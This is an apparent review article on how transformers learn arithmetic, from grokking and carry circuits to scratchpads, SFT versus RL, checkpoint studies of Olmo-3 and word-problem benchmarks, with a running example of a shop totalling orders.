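Some networks learn a rule from answers alone. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Here they ran from 0 to 112 and then started again at 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and was scored only on its answers.

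The network soon got every training answer right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. At that point, it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network computes its answers. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, much as larger models do with their helix. For each possible answer c to a + b, it computes

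cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and adds up the results. Each cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. One cosine isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five cosines count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. So it does use this method, and the method works for every pair, including the 70% left out of the network's training.

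The method formed gradually, long before accuracy rose, while the network still depended on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped as the memorised part disappeared. This happened only with regularisation, here a constant pressure in training towards small weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work, describes an explanation in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and the pressure towards small weights favours the more efficient of the two. Regularisation and long training don't always produce a rule, though. GPT-3's accuracy on larger products did not rise after 60 passes, which Dziri and colleagues tentatively attribute to the difficulty of multiplication.

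Modular addition also can't test whether a network generalises to longer numbers, because the task has only 113 numbers and the network saw all of them in training. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) has a similar limit. Its small networks learned to convert numbers below 1,000 into other bases and got 99.83% of unseen combinations right, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove they would generalise without limit.

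Hu and colleagues also tried removing a block from modular addition, with 59 numbers on the clock face. Networks that trained on a random 80% of the pairs learned the task perfectly. Five networks trained on 92% of the pairs, with a single block missing, and all of them gave wrong answers in parts of that block. Missing digit pairs can't explain these errors, because the numbers here have no tens column. This is probably the best evidence that networks need examples from every region, even in a setting that usually produces an exact method.

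One reason may be that no other answer in the training data depends on the missing ones. If a network gets a sum in the block wrong, nothing in training corrects it. An experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) supports this explanation. Gray trained small networks on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell in the next row becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells above it are 1. There are eight patterns of three cells, and training never checked the network's answer for one of them. Any method based on similar cases gets that pattern wrong, because changing a single cell reverses the answer.

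Some of the networks still got the hidden pattern right. They had to predict several rows, so a wrong answer for that pattern led to errors in later cells, which the training did check. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded in the first 50 passes. In a larger rule with 8 of 32 patterns hidden, all ten networks succeeded when training covered four rows, and none did when it covered only the next row. So transformers can learn a case without ever seeing its answer, provided that something else in the training depends on that answer.

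### Rare carries

Ordinary addition is a harder test than modular addition because a carry can travel through many columns. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small networks on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The training again used no written steps and scored only the digits and sign of the answer, although each digit got its own error signal.

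Their early networks failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. In earlier work, for example, a one-layer network added 555 and 446 and got 901 instead of 1,001. A column passes a carry along when its two digits add up to 9, which random digits do only a tenth of the time, so the chance of four such columns in a row at any given place is one in 10,000. A network can therefore do very well on random sums without learning to handle such long carries.

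Quirke and colleagues therefore changed 60% of the training examples to make such rare cases more common. This alone didn't reduce the error, and the smallest network that worked well had two layers with three attention heads each. With both changes, 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million questions.

| Task | Networks trained | Fewer than 10 mistakes per million |
|---|---|---|
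| Addition | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 2 |
| Both | 23 | 14 |

The addition networks follow an exact method that works from left to right. They classify each column as carrying, not carrying, or undecided if its digits add up to 9. An undecided column carries only if the column to its right does, and that column may also be undecided. The units column is never undecided, because nothing carries into it.

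Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B often got sums like 147 + 255 wrong. The tens digits here add up to 9, so whether they carry into the hundreds depends on whether the units carry. The network therefore has the correct first digit before it writes anything.

The evidence for this method is strong. Quirke and colleagues found the same set of components in all 27 networks that could add accurately, and tested four of them in more depth. When they switched only the carry that decides an answer digit, exactly the digits that depend on it changed. One five-digit network retained 94% of its accuracy when they kept 48 of its 152 components and replaced the activity of the others with averages, but it retained none when they picked the 48 at random.

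Comparing these networks with GPT-2 suggests that the share of possible questions in the training data matters less than whether the data contain every part of the calculation, including each pair of digits in each column and long chains of carries. GPT-2 was trained on more than 95% of all possible sums and still failed in the gap. A five-digit network was trained on at most 4 million of 10 billion possible questions, or 0.04%, and got nearly all of the rest right.

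Networks also tend to learn these parts at different times. According to *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), they learn the digits of an answer partly independently and master cases without carries first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that they learn addition from the highest digit down, the reverse of the order taught in school. A network partway through training may therefore get typical sums right but fail on those with long chains of carries.

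Even a good design doesn't guarantee success. Two six-digit subtraction networks of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, differed only in their random starting point. One made 2 mistakes per million and the other 3,889. Each network handled numbers of only one length, so these results don't show that the networks can generalise to other lengths. Quirke and colleagues also don't claim that large language models add in this way.

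### Why four-digit products are harder

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies the multiplication of two four-digit numbers, a task on which answer-only training usually fails. One of its examples, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, shows why the task is hard. Each digit of the answer comes from a running sum, which adds the digit products for that digit's column to the carry from the previous column.

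| Place | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

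The units digit needs only one product. The thousands digit needs four, plus a carry that depends on all six products to its right.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80,800 such problems, with the digits written from the units up. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the answers. It quickly learned the units, the tens and the highest digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions, and a network with 12 layers did no better. (Size may still help, since they cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.)

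Bai and colleagues trained a network of the same small size to 100% accuracy by starting with worked steps in the training data and gradually removing them. In its first layer, each attention head takes one pair of digits and stores their product at the position of an earlier token. When the network writes a digit, its second layer collects the stored products for that digit's column. The network trained only on answers had not learned to do this. It had settled on a solution that small changes to its weights could not improve, probably because storing the products is useless until a later layer can collect them.

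Bai and colleagues then went back to questions and answers without steps, and added one training signal. At each answer digit, a simple readout from the network had to predict the running sum as well. The quantity that training tries to reduce became

ordinary error + λ × (error in the running sum)²,

averaged over the digits, where λ sets the weight of the added part. With this signal, the two-layer network got 99% of the answers right. For the thousands digit above, the ordinary signal indicates only that the answer is 9, while the added one also indicates that the running sum is 49. The network never writes that number down, but the training does supply it, so this is no longer answer-only training. The result shows that the network always had room for the method and that the answers alone didn't lead it there.

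A year later, in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network on a million products, using questions and answers alone. They put a space between the digits, so that 0456 became 0 4 5 6. The network got 89% of the answers right in its best run, and 80% and 78% in two others. Without the spaces, it got 1% right, though they tried this only once. As in the addition study, they chose the training examples so that products with many carries were well represented.

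They suggest that the space gives the network a free position to work out the next digit. When they replaced the activity there with activity from a problem that had a different carry, the digit usually changed to match, at least for some columns. The remaining errors were mostly off by one, in the middle digits. They haven't yet tested whether the spaces help for this reason or just by giving the network more positions to compute with.

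*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for networks only because they receive the digits in a line. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid instead, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a special-purpose network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. This is a good argument about multiplication, but a language model reading an order still receives the digits in a line.

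A single line of an order, such as 24 × 18.99, is easier than these products. No column needs more than two products of digits, and GPT-3 learned problems of that size almost perfectly. The total of a whole order is much harder, because with ten such lines, a middle digit of the total can depend on 20 products of digits and every carry from the right. Training a model on past orders and their totals is therefore more like training it on four-digit products than on single lines.

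### When the shop changes its prices

A shop might fine-tune a model on its past orders and their totals, and then raise some prices. No published study seems to test exactly this, but one of Hu and colleagues' tasks comes close. They trained GPT-2 to answer a pair of numbers (a, b) with a + 2b + 3. This could be the total for a items at $1 and b items at $2, plus $3 for delivery, with the prices never appearing in the question. GPT-2 got every test order right when the orders were split randomly between training and testing. When they removed orders with 40 to 60 of both items from the training data, it again made errors on those orders.

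Real sales records have gaps like this, because few customers buy 12 staplers and 15 folders together. The shop would probably miss the problem if it tested the model on a random sample of past orders, since GPT-2 passed that kind of test perfectly.

A change in prices is a different problem, and better coverage of past orders doesn't solve it. For four items with prices p₁ to p₄ and quantities q₁ to q₄, the total is

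q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + q₄p₄.

Four suitable orders are enough to work out all four prices. So a network could store the prices in its weights, multiply and add correctly for any quantities, and still be wrong on every order that includes an item with a new price. It would have learned a procedure for the quantities but an answer pattern for the prices. If the questions don't include the price list, no model could do better, because neither its training nor the question contains the new price.

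If every training question includes the same price list, the outcome is harder to predict. A model can get every training answer right either by reading the list or by memorising the prices, so the training doesn't favour reading. A pretrained model can already look up prices in a list, and fine-tuning might preserve that ability or replace it with recall of the memorised prices.

Research is mixed on whether models rely more on stored knowledge or on the prompt when the two conflict. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models rely more on stored knowledge as the prompt gets longer, which would be a problem for a shop with a long price list. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) found that models tend to ignore what they know and depend too much on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that attention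 heads can switch between promoting the prompt and memory when the degree of conflict changes slightly. These studies concern facts, though, and a price that a model has seen in thousands of training examples might be harder to override.

A fairly small experiment could settle the question. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one model on three versions of the same orders, then raise the notebook's price from 3.75 to 5.12. This would raise the stationery order's total before the discount from 47.64 to 53.12.

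| Price list in the training questions | Likely total after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 47.64 |
| The same list every time | 47.64 or 53.12 |
| A list with different prices every time | 53.12 |

A model trained with different prices every time has to read the list, because memorized prices would give it wrong answers during training. It could still make arithmetic mistakes or fail on prices well outside the training range, so the test should include some such prices.

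For each wrong total, the researchers could compute

(answer − old total) / (new total − old total).

A value of 0 means the model used the old price, while an arithmetic slip would usually give some other value. They should also test the original model, to see whether fine-tuning made models worse at reading prices, and repeat each version from several random starting points, because those mattered so much for subtraction. Lists of 4, 40 and 400 items would show whether models use memorized prices more often when the list is long. If the models trained on a fixed list gave the new total as reliably as those trained on varying prices, the shop could fine-tune on its records as they are, with the price list attached. If they gave the old total, the shop would first have to make up orders with other prices and add them to the training data.

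## Do worked steps or rewards for correct answers teach a procedure?

A network trained only on answers often doesn't learn to compute carries and running sums. Developers can instead put those intermediate results into the training examples, or let the model write its own steps and reward it when the answer is right. Models such as Olmo 3 are trained both ways, so it's hard to tell what each method contributes.

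### One carry at a time

Training on written steps is older than ChatGPT. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had models write out column addition in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. Their training example for 29 + 57 looks like this, with C for the carry:

| Text in the training example | What it records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The two numbers, with nothing carried yet |
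| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, with nothing to carry |
| 0 8 6 | All the digits |
| 8 6 | The final answer |

The model needs only one pair of digits and the carry from the line above to write each line. There are 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so 200 different steps are enough to add any two numbers, however long.

Like any chain of thought, the scratchpad gives longer problems more passes through the network, and later passes can read earlier results. Nye and colleagues also expected it to remove small errors. If a network only estimates a carry, as Wen and colleagues think Qwen3-4B does, the uncertainty can affect later digits. A written carry has to be 0 or 1. (If the model writes the wrong one, of course, it will read the wrong one back.)

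Researchers fine-tuned models with up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums. Above a certain size, models learned to add when they wrote out the intermediate steps in a scratchpad, but even the largest model failed without it.

They also tested a task closer to totaling an order: evaluating expressions such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad listed the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, as a bill would. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way got 50.7% right, compared with 31.8% without the steps. The model still had to do the small calculation for each term without intermediate steps, which may be why the scratchpad didn't help more.

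The amount of detail matters a lot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, wrote the same sums in four ways. For 128 + 367, the plain format gives 495 and the reversed format gives 594, with the units first. A short scratchpad lists the digit and carry for each column. A detailed one also states how many digits each number has, repeats the digits still to be added and writes out each column's sum. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples in each format:

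| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 84.8% |
| Reversed answer | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Short scratchpad | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The short scratchpad made subtraction far worse than no steps at all. Lee and colleagues suspect that 1,000 terse examples weren't enough for GPT-3 to unlearn its usual way of subtracting. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 sums, it also did worse with a scratchpad than with plain answers, but it did much better once they gave it 5,000 scratchpad examples. Detailed examples use many more tokens than plain ones, 281 versus 13 in the small networks that Lee and colleagues trained from scratch.

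### Longer numbers than in training

If worked steps teach a procedure, a model should be able to add numbers longer than those it was trained on. Hu and colleagues tried to achieve this by stating the rules as well as the steps. They put a short Python program for column addition in the prompt and trained the model to quote the line of code it was using at each step and update the variables.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, trained small networks on questions and answers with no written steps. They reversed all numbers to put the units first and labelled each digit by its position within its number, so digits with the same place value always had the same label.

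The best models of late 2026 add hundred-digit numbers without special training, so these experiments no longer reflect what the best models can do. They are still useful because the researchers controlled the lengths of the numbers in training.

| Study | What the training added | Digits in training | Longest numbers solved | Where it broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Digits and carries written out | 1–8 | 10 (the longest tested), only in part | Smaller models did worse at 9 and 10 digits |
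| Lee and colleagues | Detailed scratchpad | 1–3 | 3 | 4 digits |
| Hu and colleagues | Rules quoted at every step | 1–5 | 12 for GPT-3.5 (over 95% right), 9 for Llama-2-7B (91.1%) | Slips in copying lists of digits |
| McLeish and colleagues | Position labels, no written steps | 1–20 | 100 (up to 99%), 120 (at least 95%) | Positions outside the range of labels seen in training |

The failure at four digits is more informative than the table suggests. Given 8465 + 3541, the network trained by Lee and colleagues wrote that the numbers were 846 and 351. It then added the columns and got 1,197, the correct sum of those two numbers. It had learned to add the columns, and its mistake was in copying the numbers. But when the researchers supplied all but one of the steps, it still answered 1,006 instead of 12,006.

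Networks trained without worked steps were just as limited to the number lengths in their training data. One trained only on one-digit and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers, and another trained on numbers of up to seven digits failed at eight. Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks learned a mapping for particular lengths, which is more than memorised answers but less than a flexible algorithm.

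Hu and colleagues found a similar split between choosing a step and carrying it out. Their models always selected the right rule but sometimes got a basic operation wrong. For example, removing the last digit from 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7 should leave 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, but the model occasionally removed the 3 as well. These errors look like lapses in applying a known method, and they became more common with longer numbers.

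The position labels support this reading, because they help only with keeping track of places. McLeish and colleagues started the labels at a random point between 1 and 100 in training, so networks trained on numbers of at most 20 digits still learned labels up to about 120. The networks could therefore add numbers of up to roughly 120 digits, six times as long as any in training, although they were trained only on answers.

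But the labels helped much less on other tasks. In multiplication, accuracy was nearly perfect only within the training range of 15 digits. McLeish and colleagues also trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers. With the labels, a network sorted 69% of lists correctly when the numbers grew from 10 digits to 30, but only 10% when the lists grew from ten numbers to 30 (21% with another way of encoding positions). A bigger order mostly has more lines, not more digits, so the good results on long numbers may be weak evidence about long orders.

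Hu and colleagues also repeated their missing-block test with a scratchpad, again leaving out sums near 50 + 50. GPT-2 could now solve 42 + 43. No training sum had 4 + 4 in the tens column, but the model had seen 4 + 4 in the units column and could reuse it. It failed on 47 + 48, where the tens column needs 4 + 4 + 1. That step appeared nowhere in training, because nothing carries into the units column.

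They take this as evidence that even a scratchpad doesn't teach a rule. That conclusion seems too strong by their own definition of rule-based reasoning, since a training set can easily cover 200 small steps. GPT-2 seems to have learned the procedure with some entries missing from its addition table. Still, a person who knew that 4 + 4 = 8 would have no trouble adding the 1.

### When a king is no longer worth 10

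*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example solutions with reinforcement learning (RL) on checked answers. The task was a card game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards, each exactly once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the current rule both times, so the model did not have to infer it.

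Researchers briefly fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then gave copies of it equal amounts of either reinforcement learning or more fine-tuning. In a card game with new card values, the starting model solved 11.5% of hands. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, and more fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task where the directions changed from compass points to "left" and "right", reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, and more fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

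Changing a king's value from 10 to 13 is much like changing an item's price. The result is therefore relevant to a shop that fine-tunes a model on past orders with the same price list in every example. In the card game, a model trained with the same card values every time got worse at using values stated in the prompt.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model solved only 15% of hands, and its gain depended on a checking program that responded to each attempt and let the model try again. With ten attempts per hand, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points, but with a single attempt it added only 0.48. Reinforcement learning also required the right amount of initial fine-tuning. Without any, the model rambled and no run improved. After too much, the model kept applying the old card values even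 with reinforcement learning.

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reply that poor generalization comes from the training examples, not from fine-tuning itself. A model that always sees the same instructions can learn to ignore them. When they varied the instructions, fine-tuned models could follow new ones, and when they added worked steps, the models also did better on harder problems, such as hands with five cards or unfamiliar values. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes changing the data, by filtering the fine-tuning examples to close the gap with reinforcement learning in models that handle images.

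The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Chu and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned on one fixed rule can learn only the answers for that rule, and Lin and Zhang showed that varied examples prevent this. These results suggest that the shop would do better to train on many different price lists, whichever method it uses.

### One model at three stages of training

Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) tests checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct taken after each of its last three training stages: imitation, preference pairs (better and worse responses), and reinforcement learning on checked answers, which produced the final model. Each checkpoint did 384 additions, a third each with two, four and six digits. It did every sum twice, once giving only the answer and once writing out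 its steps.

The comparison covers only the sums for which both replies ended within 2,048 tokens.

| Checkpoint | Sums compared | Answer only | With steps | Change in points (95% interval) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 (0.0 to 9.9) | 0.134 |
| After preference pairs | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 (−8.0 to 2.6) | 0.410 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 (1.7 to 10.7) | 0.034 |

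Only the final model's gain is statistically significant. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to benefit from its steps, because a significant gain in one row and a non-significant gain in another don't establish a difference between them. Dalton tested that difference directly on the 290 sums that both the imitation checkpoint and the final model had completed. Writing out steps added 2.4 points for the imitation checkpoint and 6.2 for the final model. The 3.8-point gap could easily be chance (interval −2.1 to 9.7, p = 0.255).

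On those 290 sums, the two checkpoints scored almost the same when they answered immediately, at 86.6% and 86.9%. If reinforcement learning changed anything here, it changed the written steps, not the arithmetic the model does in a single pass.

The comparison leaves out sums with unfinished replies. The final model sometimes got stuck and never finished, especially with six digits, where only 63 of its 128 pairs of replies were complete. If unfinished replies count as failures, as they would for a customer, the imitation checkpoint got 322 of the 384 sums right with written steps. The final model got at least 271, a count that excludes any sums it solved with steps but failed to finish when asked for only the answer. The last stage of training may therefore have made the model less dependable on the task as a whole, at least with this token limit.

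Dalton then swapped the steps between checkpoints, so that one checkpoint wrote them and another gave the answer. On 77 sums with four or six digits, the three checkpoints did about equally well when they received the same steps, and all of them did best with steps from the final model. A separate run on 100 sums with two or four digits gives the numbers:

| Checkpoint giving the answer | No steps | Steps from imitation checkpoint | Steps from final model |
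|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

The final model wrote better steps but showed no sign of using steps better. The imitation checkpoint's steps had originally led to 90 correct answers and the final model's to 97, so the accuracies in the table are close to what a model would get by copying the conclusion of the steps it was given. In ten cases, the imitation checkpoint's steps had led to a wrong answer on a sum that both checkpoints could do without steps. Given those steps, the imitation checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final model repeated it seven times.

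Both checkpoints did better on these short sums without steps. When Dalton cut the steps off two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to around 20%. Half-finished working seems to make a model miss an answer it could have given immediately.

### Looking for the carry

If the model runs the school procedure internally, something in it should represent the carry, and changing that should change the answer predictably. Dalton's probes could partly read the carries from the model's activity. At the end of the prompt, they identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the imitation checkpoint and 74% in the final model, so reinforcement learning had made little difference to their accuracy. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time.

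Dalton tried three methods of flipping the carry between 0 and 1 in cases where this should change exactly one digit of the answer, but none worked reliably. Pushing the activity in the direction found by the probes had no more effect than pushing it in random directions. The second method learned which part of the activity to swap between two sums, and it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test cases for the imitation checkpoint and 12.5% for the final model. The third method copied activity directly from a sum with the opposite carry and never produced the predicted answer.

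Despite these failures, the model could have an internal carry spread over more tokens and layers than the methods reached. But nobody has yet found in this model the exact, movable carry that a column-by-column procedure would use.

The carries in the text were easier to disrupt. In 51 four-digit sums, Dalton hid parts of the model's own working from it. Hiding only the statement that used a carry did little more harm than hiding a random one, probably because the statement before it usually gave the same carry. Hiding both made the final model change the relevant digit more often than hiding two random statements did. Other digits changed too, and some replies never ended, so the missing carry can't fully explain the effect.

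In a further test, the models had to give the digits of the answer in reverse, units first. Column addition produces the digits in that order, so this should be no harder for a model that follows it. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7% for the imitation checkpoint and from 85.9% to 56.9% for the final model. The reversed test used different sums, but chance is unlikely to explain drops of that size. The final model lost less accuracy here, but it lost more than the others when vertical bars separated the digits of the question.

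All of this evidence comes from one family of 7-billion-parameter models. Each stage of training also used different data, so even a clear difference between checkpoints wouldn't show that the reward caused it.

### Which documents the reasoning draws on

A model may already know how to add in steps before any of this training begins. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigates where such knowledge comes from in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 5 million pretraining documents and measured each one's influence on the models' answers. Roughly, the method estimates how much more likely an answer would have been if training had given a document slightly more weight.

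They did this for 40 factual questions per model, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. The models wrote out their steps.

If the models were retrieving stored answers, documents containing those answers should be near the top when ranked by influence. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

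| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of at least one step in lower-ranked documents, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

The documents that did rank highly often demonstrated a method. For every slope question, the 35-billion-parameter model's top 100 included a document that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. The factual questions mostly lacked this overlap. Code strongly influenced the answers to the reasoning questions in general.

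Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is a small part of the pretraining text, so the most influential documents could be missing from it. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found are so relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data and chose only tasks the models could do at least 80% of the time.

The study is good evidence that the models weren't recalling memorised answers, but weaker evidence that they learned an exact procedure, because many of the influential documents contain similar arithmetic with other numbers. A network could learn the school method from those documents, but it could also learn to work out a sum's approximate size and its last digit separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The slope questions are stronger evidence of a procedure, because the influential documents for them contain the general formula.

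If demonstrations of methods matter this much, more of them should help. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models briefly on abstract procedural data, before any ordinary text, improves what they later learn from language, code and mathematics.

### New methods or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods or gets it to use methods it already has. Dalton leans towards the second view and cites earlier research which found that models often have the mechanisms for reasoning before this training, and that the training helps them use those mechanisms more productively.

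One argument for that view is that the reward can only reinforce something the model has written, so the model has to succeed occasionally for training to begin. Suppose an order takes 60 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole order correctly about once in 22 attempts, which is often enough for training to work with. At 80%, it succeeds about once in 650,000 attempts, and training would hardly start. The card game fits this argument, since reinforcement learning failed completely on a model that couldn't yet produce a usable answer.

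But the argument doesn't rule out new methods. A model could start with three-line orders, become more accurate at each step, and then succeed often enough on longer orders to learn from those. By the end it might correctly total orders that it would almost never have got right before. Whether that counts as a new method or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "method" is defined.

The large gains of reasoning models on running totals don't settle the question either, because the models they outperformed had to answer without writing anything first. A fairer comparison would let the earlier models write as much before answering.

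For ordinary arithmetic, the second view fits the evidence better. Pretraining text contains many worked sums. GPT-3.5 learned to follow Hu and colleagues' rules from 100 examples, while the weaker Llama-2-7B needed about 150,000, which suggests that the stronger model already had most of what it needed. In Olmo 3, the last training stage left immediate answers and readable carries almost unchanged. The imitation checkpoint could also use the final model's steps about as well as the final model could.

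Addition may be a poor test because every model has seen so much of it. Researchers could invent an operation that appears in no training text, such as column addition in which a column carries 2 whenever it reaches 7. They would explain the rule in the prompt, train the model with reinforcement learning on numbers of up to five digits, and then test it on 20-digit numbers. The original model, without this training, would get the same prompt and thousands of attempts at each problem. If the original model never found the answers that the trained model gave reliably, that would be good evidence that the reward had taught a new procedure.

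## How do models do on worded problems, bills, fees and taxes?

Customers describe an order to a chatbot in a sentence or two, and the model has to work out which numbers matter and which rules apply before it can add anything up. The best models of October 2026 multiplied 20-digit numbers without a mistake, yet current models still get many questions about money wrong. Most studies record only whether the final answer was right, so finding out how many of the errors come from arithmetic takes extra work.

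### Familiar problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of school maths word problems. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, leading models now solve more than 95% of them. But the problems have been public since 2021, so a model may have learned some of the solutions in training.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into thousands of variants with different numbers. Changing only the numbers could lower a model's accuracy significantly. The survey takes this as a sign that models had memorised solution templates. If so, their success on the original problems came partly from learned answer patterns.

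A companion test, GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant numerical detail to each problem. For the stationery order, the detail might be "three of the folders are slightly bent". The subtotal is still 47.64, but a model that leaves out those folders gets 45.69. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65% in some models.

Both results have other possible explanations. New numbers can be harder to calculate with as well as less familiar. Seven boxes at $38.65 need the same reasoning as four boxes at $5, but the multiplication is easier to get wrong. A drop in accuracy is good evidence of memorised templates only if the new numbers are about as easy to calculate with as the old ones. People usually mention things for a reason, so a model might take the remark about the bent folders to mean that the customer won't pay for them. The model would then have misread the customer, but its arithmetic could still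 be correct.

Aoxin Ni's survey also includes a 2026 retest of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, with Gemini 3 tested at both minimal and high reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM-Symbolic and on NumericBench, a test of basic number skills.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, new numbers | 96.8 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 78.2 |
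| GSM-Symbolic, new numbers and an added clause | 94.3 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 56.3 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic in context | 84.8 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| NumericBench, numbers of different lengths | 78.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| NumericBench, lists of 100 numbers | 98.3 | 33.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |

The gap seems to have closed for GPT-5.4. It scores 96.8% on problems with new numbers, about what leading models score on the original problems, and the added clause lowers its score by only 2.5 points.

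The other GSM-Symbolic scores are too doubtful to count as evidence that Claude and Gemini still depend on memorised templates. Claude did almost ten points better on the longer problems, which should be harder. Gemini with minimal reasoning solved only about a quarter of the problems, and changing the numbers is unlikely to lower a leading model's score by some 70 points. The software that extracted answers from the replies may have missed many correct ones. The survey gives no sample sizes, so it's unclear how much these scores could vary by chance.

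The retest has no problems with irrelevant details, so it doesn't show whether newer models would still leave out the bent folders.

It does give figures for the survey's point that reasoning can make easy calculations worse. On a set of basic number tasks, high reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on long numbers from 63.4% to 85.0% but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter numbers, which include most prices. High reasoning also used 21 times as many tokens.

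### Large decimals and long lists

The NumericBench arithmetic scores look too low next to the results for bare products, but the size of the numbers probably explains the gap. In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used numbers with one to six digits before the decimal point and three after it. A quarter of the questions are multiplications, and the largest involve two nine-digit numbers.

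A multiplication with two digits before the decimal point can exceed the load at which GPT-5.4's accuracy falls to half on the curves from Balter and colleagues. Multiplications at least this large make up 21% of the original test, though an ordinary bill has none. If GPT-5.4 got most of them wrong, that alone would explain its 15.8% error rate. This is only a plausible explanation, because the survey doesn't break scores down by operation.

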